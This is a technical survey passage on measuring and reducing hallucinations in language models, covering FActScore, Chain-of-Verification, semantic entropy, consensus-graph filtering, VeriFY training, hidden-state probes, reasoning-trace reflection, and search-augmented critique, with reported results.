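Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used measure of this kind. Its unit is the atomic fact, a short statement with one piece of information. For example, "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist" contains two, her birthplace and her profession. Annotators or software compare each claim with a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and the score of a text is:

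supported claims / all claims in the text

A model's score is the average over the texts it wrote, excluding prompts it declined to answer. The measure assumes the source settles every claim beyond dispute and does not contradict itself. It also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birthplace counts no more than a wrong minor award.

Min and colleagues had annotators check language models' biographies of 183 people. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% of those by ChatGPT and 71.5% of those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and claims late in a text were less accurate than early ones. Checking whole sentences would have missed much of this variation, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

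An unsupported claim is not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Seven conflicted only with the Wikipedia page as a whole, often because the page left out something it would probably have mentioned if it were true. Annotators had mislabeled three others.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic scorer. One model splits the text into claims. Another judges whether Wikipedia passages fetched by a search program support each claim. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but the scorer was less reliable on individual claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same two steps and assumptions. Other tools, such as SAFE and FacTool, also split texts into claims and compare them with retrieved evidence (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues,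 *Do I Really Know?*, 2026).

The score measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are true, but not recall, the share of the relevant true claims that the text includes. A model can therefore raise its score by making fewer claims. If a biography has six true claims and four false ones, deleting three false ones raises precision from 60% to 86% without adding any information. A text whose only claim is that someone is a Russian footballer can score 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession. They recommend reporting the response rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

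### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification is a form of self-critique that tests a draft's claims one at a time. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

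In one example, the model has to name politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When given verification questions about where each was born, the model answers Chicago, Queens and Boston, so its revised list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The simplest version writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft still in the prompt, which makes the answers more likely to repeat the draft's false claims. A "factored" version avoids this by putting each question in a fresh prompt without the draft. The most elaborate version also uses a separate prompt for each question to compare the new answer with the draft before the final revision.

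The form of the question matters for the same reason. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the doubtful claim in the prompt, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found examples in which ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims, true or not. When the model answered each question separately, open questions gave a precision of 22% on one set of list tasks, compared with 19% for yes/no questions.

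The main tests used Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. The table shows automatically scored results for biographies. The counts of true and false claims are estimates based on multiplying the average precision by the average number of claims.

| Version | Precision | Claims per biography | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
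| Answers written with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Answers written separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Separate answers, then a comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method halved the number of false claims and lost, on average, about half a true claim per biography. Hiding the draft helped, but the explicit comparison helped more. The gain came from choosing which claims to remove rather than simply shortening the text. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, precision rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

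The effect on true claims varied across other tasks. For lists such as politicians born in a given city, the best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. On 418 questions with answers in several parts, precision rose from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%, so the method can also add right answers.

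Separate questions help partly because they are easier. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's draft lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Recalling where a named politician was born is easier than thinking of politicians born in a particular city. This fits the evidence that models store many facts they cannot readily recall, and that they can recall some of them when asked a different question.

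Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that their method, Chain-of-Verification, beat PerplexityAI by 71.4% to 61.6% on an automatic scorer. This comparison is unreliable because the scorer underrated PerplexityAI. Human annotators had given the same PerplexityAI biographies 71.5%. PerplexityAI's biographies also contained more than three times as many claims, and it still did better on very rare facts.

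The model answers separate questions from the same memory it used for the draft, so a falsehood it has learned can survive the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without external data the method may confirm incorrect responses, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

### Removing claims that vary between samples

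Another approach compares several complete texts sampled from the model, because invented details, such as guessed birthdays, tend to change from one sample to the next. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) uses these inconsistencies to detect likely inventions.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, turns the amount of disagreement into a number. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the samples, the entropy is:

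−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, five matching answers have an entropy of 0, a three-to-two split has 0.67, and five different answers have 1.61. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Different wordings of the same answer do not raise this entropy, although they would raise a measure of disagreement between word sequences.

This kind of warning doesn't provide a better answer to a short question, but it lets software delete a doubtful claim from a biography and keep the rest. In a hypothetical example, a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 15 true and five false. It then writes four more biographies of the same person, and a filter keeps only the claims that appear in enough of the five texts.

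| Claims kept | True | False | Precision | True claims retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in the first text | 15 | 5 | 75% | 100% |
| Those in at least three of the five texts | 12 | 1 | 92% | 80% |
| Those in all five texts | 9 | 1 | 90% | 60% |

The three-text rule removes four false claims, such as an invented birth date that differs in each text, and three true but minor claims that the other texts seldom mention. One false claim, for example that the person attended a famous university, appears in all five texts, so it remains. The five-text rule also keeps that claim but discards three more true ones, so precision falls slightly. Beyond a certain point, requiring more agreement shortens the biography without making it more accurate.

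### Consensus graphs

Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, built a filter of this kind that assembles a new text from the parts that samples share. It works as follows:

1. A model writes five responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.9.
2. An alignment algorithm, adapted from one that biologists use to compare protein sequences, lines the responses up word by word and finds the stretches of text common to all five.
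3. Between these stretches, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, groups passages that have the same meaning.
4. The program keeps each passage whose share of the responses reaches a chosen threshold. With five responses, a threshold of 0.3 requires two and a threshold of 0.5 requires three.
5. The second model repairs the grammar of the result, or abstains if only fragments remain.

The network of shared and differing passages is the consensus graph. Word alignment handles much of the process with little compute. In a test on biographies of 25 people, the method used 82% fewer tokens from the second model and had slightly higher precision than an earlier method that had a model break every response into claims. The repair step could introduce new errors, but when Ghosh and colleagues inspected 25 biographies by hand, it had dropped one claim and added none.

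The test used biographies of 100 people, scored with FActScore. The table compares the average original response with the filtered text. Claim counts are averages per biography written, and the last column shows how often the model or the filter produced a biography.

| Model | Text | Precision | True claims | False claims | Biographies written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Average response | 68.1% | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% |
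| Qwen2.5-72B | In at least two of five | 71.5% | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | In at least three of five | 79.5% | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Average response | 64.1% | 16.4 | 6.5 | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | In at least two of five | 82.7% | 22.2 | 2.7 | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | In at least three of five | 84.5% | 18.4 | 1.8 | 43% |
| OLMo-2-32B | Average response | 74.0% | 26.0 | 7.8 | 98% |
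| OLMo-2-32B | In at least two of five | 81.5% | 26.8 | 4.6 | 92% |
| OLMo-2-32B | In at least three of five | 86.2% | 18.7 | 2.8 | 83% |

Part of the gain comes from writing nothing about obscure people. For the people the looser filter skipped, Qwen's original responses had an average precision of only 31%. Counting these people as having no claims gives a fairer comparison. The looser filter then left the number of true claims per person almost unchanged, at 19.2 compared with 18.6 originally, and reduced false claims from 8.2 to 5.6. The stricter filter removed about 69% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones.

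The looser filter can keep as many true claims as an average response because it combines passages from different responses. If two responses mention an award and two others mention a marriage, the new text can include both. Abstention looks better in Ghosh and colleagues' charts of precision against true claims, because they count precision as 100% when the filter produces no biography.

Simpler methods did worse. Choosing the shortest of Qwen's five responses raised precision by less than one point, which again shows that brevity alone does little. Asking a model to write a consensus of the five raised precision by about one point and left slightly more false claims than before. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had 56% precision, with 15 false claims per biography. Ghosh and colleagues also used the graph to guide self-critique, directing the model to the places where its responses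 differed. On Qwen's biographies, this gave 71% precision and 15.3 true claims, compared with 72% and 20.8 for the looser filter. For mathematics problems, where one step depends on another, guided critique worked better than assembling common passages.

The best threshold depends on how accurate the model is on the subject. For very famous people, even a passage that appears in only one response is usually true, so a strict filter mostly discards accurate information, while a high threshold is safer for obscure people. A user who doesn't know which case applies has to choose between a fuller text and a more reliable one.

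The filter also helped when a prompt had no truthful answer, as in a test that requested scientific references supporting false statements. Qwen's hallucination rate fell from 66% to 8% with the stricter filter, mainly because it responded to only 11% of the requests, down from 76%. Invented references tend to differ from one response to the next, so the comparison leaves little text.

### Training a model to check itself

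A model can also be trained to check its answers, as Altinisik and colleagues did with VeriFY, a method published in February 2026. Unlike Chain-of-Verification and consensus graphs, VeriFY changes the model's weights, so users cannot reproduce it with a prompt. The team tested it on short factual questions, not on biographies or reports.

In each training example, the model answers a question, then answers a related checking question without seeing its first answer. It then answers the original question again with the checking question and answer in view. A stronger model writes the checking question and judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. The example ends with an answer if they agree and an abstention if they don't. Ordinary training on these examples would also teach the model to reproduce the false answers they contain, so Altinisik and colleagues excluded those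 answers from the training objective but left them visible as context.

VeriFY reportedly cut hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3% and lowered recall by 0.4–5.7%. Recall here means the share of questions the model could have answered correctly that it still answers. The loss was larger on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that also supplied the training data. With the masking method that excluded everything up to the last false answer, the eight models withheld 5.7–15% of the correct answers they could have given on that set. Gemma-2-9B had one of the best results, with wrong answers falling from 22.0% to 10.0% of all questions and right answers falling only from 77.0% to 74.7%.

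Sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagreed did almost as well for this model, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right. For Llama-3.1-8B, sampling left only 2.1% wrong but cut right answers from 79.9% to 58.4%, while VeriFY left 9.7% wrong and kept 75.8% right. The training has a clear practical advantage for some models because it preserves more answers and does not need repeated sampling.

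Altinisik and colleagues conclude that a model must learn this kind of caution during training, but their evidence for that is weaker. The prompts they compared with VeriFY inserted an unrelated question and answer before the real question, to see whether the model's answer would change. These prompts made the models abstain too often, but they did not include VeriFY's own checking steps, so a better checking prompt might have performed better.

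### False claims that every sample repeats

The audits provide good evidence that filtering removes fabricated claims that vary from sample to sample. They cannot show that it also removes false claims the model repeats across samples, because they count the false claims that remain without recording how often each appeared in the samples.

One of Ghosh and colleagues' examples shows both kinds. Five biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko gave five different birth dates, all wrong, and the filter would remove every one. Four of the five said he came through Spartak Moscow's youth academy, which is also false, but that claim would pass both thresholds in the main experiment. A test with ten responses per person gives a rough idea of how common such claims are. Even when a passage had to appear in at least seven of the ten, Qwen's biographies contained about 1.7 unsupported claims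 each, along with 9.6 supported ones. Some of the 1.7 may be true claims that are missing from Wikipedia or were scored incorrectly, but the rest are falsehoods that the model repeated in most of its responses.

VeriFY's training data left out the hardest cases, those in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second matched it, or if the first was wrong and the second differed. They discarded repeated wrong answers because these would have taught the model to accept a false answer as correct. This was sensible, but the training data therefore had no examples of a consistent falsehood that the model should reject.

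Kim and colleagues retested published methods, including seven that rely on measures of uncertainty, one of which was SelfCheckGPT. On short questions, these seven methods corrected 29.5% of the flagged errors that some rewording could fix, but only 3.9% of those that persisted through every rewording. They detected both types about equally well, missing roughly a third of each. A filter can catch some persistent errors because the model may invent a different wrong date each time. When the models could say "I don't know" and still gave a confident wrong answer under every rewording, the methods missed half of the errors on average, though results varied widely between methods.

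Samples from other models can expose some of these errors. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) calculated semantic entropy from the pooled answers of several models. If one model always gives the same false answer and the others disagree, the pooled entropy is high even though that model's own entropy is zero. They tested how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones in 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models. On average, the pooled measure scored 5.6% higher than the team's median member but only 1.8% higher than its best member. These tests used short answers. When answers are pooled, the other models can also outvote the one that knows an obscure fact.

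## Planted errors, reasoning traces and signals inside the model

Accuracy before and after a critique cannot show whether the critique found the error. Suppose a draft multiplies 12 by 15 and gets 170. The critique mentions only missing units, but the model then redoes the problem and gets 180. Researchers would score this as a rescue, although the critique missed the mistake. If another critique correctly points to the multiplication but the revision gives 190, the answer is still scored as wrong. Researchers therefore study detection by planting errors at known places, following a model's answer through its written reasoning, or looking for signs of error in its internal activity.

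### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same erroneous words either in the model's own partial response, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. For example, a model whose own response to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" began with the answer 3 stopped without correcting it, but replied that the sum is 2 when the wrong answer was in the user's message.

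Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's response) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, and 20% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 75%. A blind spot of zero means the position of the error makes no difference. Because the measure is a ratio, a model with accuracies of 10% and 5% has a blind spot of only 50%, even though it rarely corrects either kind of error.

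The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. The tests contained 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors planted in the working, and 448 solutions with real errors made by other models. Tests of logic and object tracking gave a similar average of 62.8%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after its own errors from 57% to 90%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason. "Wait" contains no facts, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. But every test item contains an error, so the tests can't show whether "Wait" would also cause regressions, as prompts to look for errors did in the before-and-after trials.

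Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common training sets, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no word such as "Wait" or "However" that could mark a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of those examples were not about mathematics, although the tests mostly were, so the training probably taught the model to re-examine its work rather than how to solve the problems. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

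These results bear more on whether a model corrects itself unprompted than on self-critique, because a critique prompt normally gives the draft back to the model in a new message, which resembles the version with the user's error. Tsui also ran the test on errors that models had made naturally, in mathematics and on factual questions, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since they may not have known the answers to the rest. This figure is a better guide to how well a model can check its own facts than the results with planted errors, because a capable model would almost never write that 1 + 1 is 3.

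### How often reasoning changes an answer

Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they give a final answer. Within the trace, they often keep writing after they have reached an answer, with remarks such as "Wait, let me check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every place where a trace stated a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

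More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. The share that changed a wrong answer to a right one was mostly under 2%. The text after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Checking had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, reducing the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%. A more careful rule, which let the model continue to a third answer on problems likely to need it, saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, producing about a fifth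 more wrong answers than the full trace.

Training on traces with many reflections helped mainly by improving the first answer. Two models scored about four points higher when trained on traces with six reflections than when trained on traces with one, and all but 0.3 points of the gain came from better first answers. Training on reflections that corrected a mistake helped no more than training on reflections that only confirmed a right answer.

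Kang and colleagues' definition leaves out any correction a model makes before it first states an answer. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, studied these earlier changes by cutting finished traces off at many points and asking the model for its answer at each one. In 1,500 traces from a model with 7 billion parameters, the first answer to come up three times in a row, with no word of doubt, was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the completed traces. On one problem, the model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before its reasoning reached the correct answer, 46.

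Requiring more agreement did not solve the problem. One rule stopped the model after twelve successive answers matched. In 216 cases, this ended the reasoning on an answer that the model would later have changed. It prevented a correction in 155 of those cases and preserved a right answer in only 16. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules based on agreement, and none saved enough tokens while keeping the loss of accuracy within the limits they had set. A rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer saved 28% of the tokens and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy. Unlike the votes in self-consistency, the repeated answers all came from one line of reasoning, so their agreement could not correct a mistake in it.

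Kang and colleagues found that reasoning seldom changes the first answer a model reaches on its own. Mo and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they forced the model to answer before it had finished working. In the first tenth of a trace, two differently worded requests produced different answers 54% of the time, so many of the early answers were little more than placeholders. Much of the useful correction seems to happen before a model settles on an answer, whereas a critique prompt comes afterwards. Reasoning also helps models recall facts, but both studies used only mathematics, so they don't show whether checking a recalled fact contributes to that.

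### Critique with the right answer supplied

Critique should be easier if the model already has the right answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested this in *More Yap Less Meaning* with eight small models (1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters). When a model answered wrongly, they showed it its own reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that would help it solve the problem without giving the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

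Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average across questions on mathematics, logic and sports. Because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong, some of this gain may have come from simply trying again. Many hints were too general or contained faulty logic. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and the longest often contained repetition or unrelated statements.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't identify its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. But their test also requires the model to turn what it found into useful advice that doesn't reveal the answer, so a model that located the faulty step but described it badly would fail. This makes the results good evidence that small models write poor critiques, but weaker evidence that they can't detect errors. The results also may not apply to much larger models.

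Training a model to write critiques does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter programming model trained partly on judging solutions wrote ten programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program. Choosing the program with the most favourable critiques gave no improvement. The training did improve the programs the model wrote before any critique, much as training on reflections improved first answers in mathematics.

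### Predicting correctness from hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small program that predicts something from these numbers. To build a probe for correctness, researchers record the hidden states for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the label. They usually report a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

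Such probes often do better than chance. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that the signal was strongest at the words that state the answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that hidden states also predict whether an answer partway through a trace is right, and that models often keep checking answers that are already correct.

A probe can score well without detecting errors. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's hidden states after it had read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia still predicted whether the answer would be right, and did so better than the model's stated confidence, but they did poorly on mathematics. The model had not yet made an error, so the probes must have picked up something about the question, such as whether its subject was familiar. *Operational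 Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that adding hidden states to a predictor that already used features of the question raised its AUROC by only about 0.05.

Probes can also rely on superficial features of an answer, such as its length. To prevent this, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Both words followed right and wrong answers equally often, so length alone gave no clue. The method does not rule out such shortcuts completely, because a probe that can combine features could still learn that "True" is usually accurate after short answers and "False" after long ones. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other sets, so the signal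 carries over to new questions, but only modestly, at least in the three small models they tested.

How well a probe works also depends on the kind of error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compare two false statements about where someone was born. A model with no information about a woman named Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in Portland. It may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name often appears near the city's in the training text. To tell these errors apart, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions substantially, they classified the error as resulting from a learned association.

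With Llama 3, detection methods separated guesses from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for false associations was only 0.48 to 0.69. The hidden states mostly showed whether the model was recalling something about the subject, true or false. Cheang and colleagues found that false associations made up 14% of the answers about the best-known subjects but 1% of those about the least known. After training to decline to answer, the model declined 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the false associations. A shared misconception is probably closer to a false association than to a guess, so hidden states are likely to be little help in detecting errors that a vote would also miss.

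### When the written critique misses a signal

A model could have an internal signal that an answer is wrong without using it in its written critique. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of this on factual questions. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered about 7,200 trivia questions and then judged each answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, so a rejection was a useful warning, but an acceptance did little to rule out an error.

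Kumaran and colleagues then trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model had been asked to judge it. Among the wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities. The probe predicts the model's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, so it does not show that the model held correct information that its verdicts failed to reflect. When the model accepted a wrong answer, the probe had usually predicted that it would.

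The signal can also affect the model's verdict on its answer. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the representation of the answer, the model could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of this ability. Another probe weakly predicted which revisions would succeed (AUROC 0.61), while the model's stated confidence was almost useless for this. The model's internal state therefore contained a little information about which errors it could fix that did not appear in its responses. Self-correction raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, more than in most trials on factual questions.

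The difference between internal signals and written confidence looks much larger in mathematics. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether Qwen2.5-3B's solutions were right. The model's own confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The researchers interpret this as awareness of error that doesn't show in the model's text.

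However, none of their attempts to use the signal improved accuracy by much. When the probe chose among twelve solutions to each problem, 62% of its choices were right, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems. Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points, and asking it to revise only the wrong ones raised accuracy by just one. Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer because it can detect errors but can't correct them.

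A simpler possible explanation for the failure to choose well is that the probe, like some of the confidence scores used to weight votes, mainly distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. Yuan and colleagues checked this with 18 problems for which the model had produced both right and wrong solutions. The average error score was 0.48 for the wrong solutions and 0.28 for the right ones, so the probe detected some difference between them, but the scores overlapped considerably. It is also doubtful that the text concealed the errors, because the program they used to look for signs of error in it relied on word frequencies and could not follow a calculation. A more capable reader might have found the mistakes.

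An internal signal can still help decide which answers to withhold or look up, but reading it with a probe requires access to the model's hidden states, which chatbot users do not have.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied an internal signal that did affect answers. They planted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of four reasoning models and let the models continue. In 55–78% of cases on school mathematics problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. In one example, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The effect persisted on newly written problems and when the researchers hid the question, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain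 it.

They then compared the hidden states during these silent recoveries with those during ordinary right answers. They call the average difference between the two a critique vector. Adding it to a model's hidden states raised the share of mistakes the model found in solutions to advanced mathematics problems by about five points, and subtracting it lowered that share, so the vector affects error detection as well as reflecting it. But adding it also led one model to reject more correct solutions, and the gains on ordinary mathematics tests were mostly small.

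There is also evidence that some self-checking depends on identifiable parts of a model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three of the components that move information between tokens could stop the model from checking its result. The finding may not apply to factual claims, because checking in this game only means comparing a result with a given target, and factual claims come with no such target.

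Silent recovery became rare when the errors were natural. From the figures Phan and colleagues report for the same school problems, only about 5–11% of traces that went wrong naturally led to a right answer. Tsui's models caught a similarly small share of their own natural errors, although the measures differ. A planted error may be easier to notice because it usually conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written, whereas a natural error comes from the same knowledge and habits that the model uses to check it. Tests with planted errors can therefore show that a model can correct a mistake, but they probably overstate how often it will correct its own.

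Silent recoveries also show that written reasoning can be an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer. Yuan and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Lanham and others altered steps in a model's reasoning and often found that the answer stayed the same. Likewise, when a critique names a mistake and the revised answer is right, the answer may have changed for another reason. To find out, researchers would have to alter or remove the critique and see whether the model still makes the same revision.

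## Trials that add outside evidence or outside pressure

A revised answer may be better than the draft because the model reviewed its work or because it received new input before revising. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the model, question and procedure the same and changing only what the model receives before it revises: nothing new, a search result, a program's output or just a user's objection.

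Even a little outside information can help. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised their answers either after ordinary self-reflection or after being told only whether the first answer was right. Compared with self-reflection, this feedback raised accuracy by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, 7.4 points for GPT-4o and amounts in between for the other three. Part of this gain probably comes from leaving right answers alone, as in the answer-key experiments by Huang and colleagues. The models often failed to correct an answer even when told it was wrong.

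### Critique with a search engine

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, combined self-critique with a search engine. For factual questions, their procedure works as follows:

1. The model reasons step by step and gives an answer.
2. It writes a search query to test the answer. A tool sends the query to Google and returns up to 400 characters from the top page.
3. The model uses this extract to write a critique of whether the answer is plausible and true, searching again if necessary.
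4. It writes a new answer based on the critique.

The model repeats the last three steps up to three times, stopping early if its answer no longer changes. As a control, Gou and colleagues removed the search engine but kept the same prompts, so the model had to write the "evidence" itself. They used 500 questions from each of three sets, including AmbigNQ, a set of search questions with several accepted answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one.

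| Model and question set | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| Text-Davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Text-Davinci-003, TriviaQA | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Text-Davinci-003, HotpotQA | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |

With search, accuracy rose by an average of 6.7 points for ChatGPT and 5.4 for Text-Davinci-003. When the same procedure ran without search, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for ChatGPT and fell by 0.4 for Text-Davinci-003, so most of the benefit came from the search results. Search mattered least on TriviaQA, where ChatGPT already answered most questions correctly and a majority vote among ten sampled answers did just as well (75.4%).

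These models date from early 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the control is still one of the clearest of its kind. Gou and colleagues also tested whether search results help more than extra attempts. When they used the answer key to identify ChatGPT's wrong answers and let it revise only those, it scored 64.9% on average. When they used the key to pick the best of several fresh answers, it scored 61.6%.

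The outside tool made less difference in mathematics, where the model wrote a program and a Python interpreter returned the result or an error message. On word problems about tables, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 75% to 89% with the interpreter and to 87% without it. A model can find some faults in a program just by rereading it.

### Revision with retrieved passages

In a much larger trial, *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 factual questions from memory. It then received five Wikipedia passages for each question and was told to keep its draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer. Revision raised accuracy from 47.4% to between 53.7% and 57.8%, depending on the search method, although the retrieved evidence made some answers worse.

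Revision corrected wrong answers on 9.3–13.4% of all questions and made right answers wrong on 3.1–3.3%. The model fixed 18–26% of its wrong drafts and introduced errors into 6–7% of its right ones. This gain is larger than almost any reported for intrinsic self-correction on factual questions. Its exact size is less certain, because in a sample of 470 answers that a person graded, revision corrected 8.5% and made 5.7% wrong. The automated grader found similar rates on that sample, so the difference probably comes from which questions were sampled, not from lenient grading.

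In one harmful revision, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, and the top passage confirmed this, but the model switched to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentioned. A better search method produced more corrections but about as many losses. The model's stated confidence was almost no help in deciding when to revise. A separate program, trained to predict the effect of each revision, raised accuracy by another 1.1–1.3 points but still allowed 38–46% of the harmful changes.

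Outside evidence helps mainly when it contains the answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this on trivia questions that four open models had answered wrongly twice. The best-matching retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67–76% of these errors, while the best-matching sentence without it corrected 2–12%. Sentences without the answer also did harm. When models read one after answering correctly, they kept their answer 30–78% of the time, depending on the model.

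Tran needed the answer key to sort the sentences, and users don't have one. In a further test, the model corrected only 2–12% of errors when a filter kept just the evidence that contained the model's own answer. This is to be expected, since evidence supporting a wrong answer gives no reason to change it.

Revising a longer text can also remove true material. RARR, an earlier system, searches for evidence on the claims in a text and edits the unsupported ones while trying to preserve the rest. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both how many claims gain support and how much of the original supported content remains.

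### Stale pages and pages the model does not use

A page can be genuine and relevant but out of date. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies. A page from 2020 that accurately described the doctrine would now support a wrong answer about current law.

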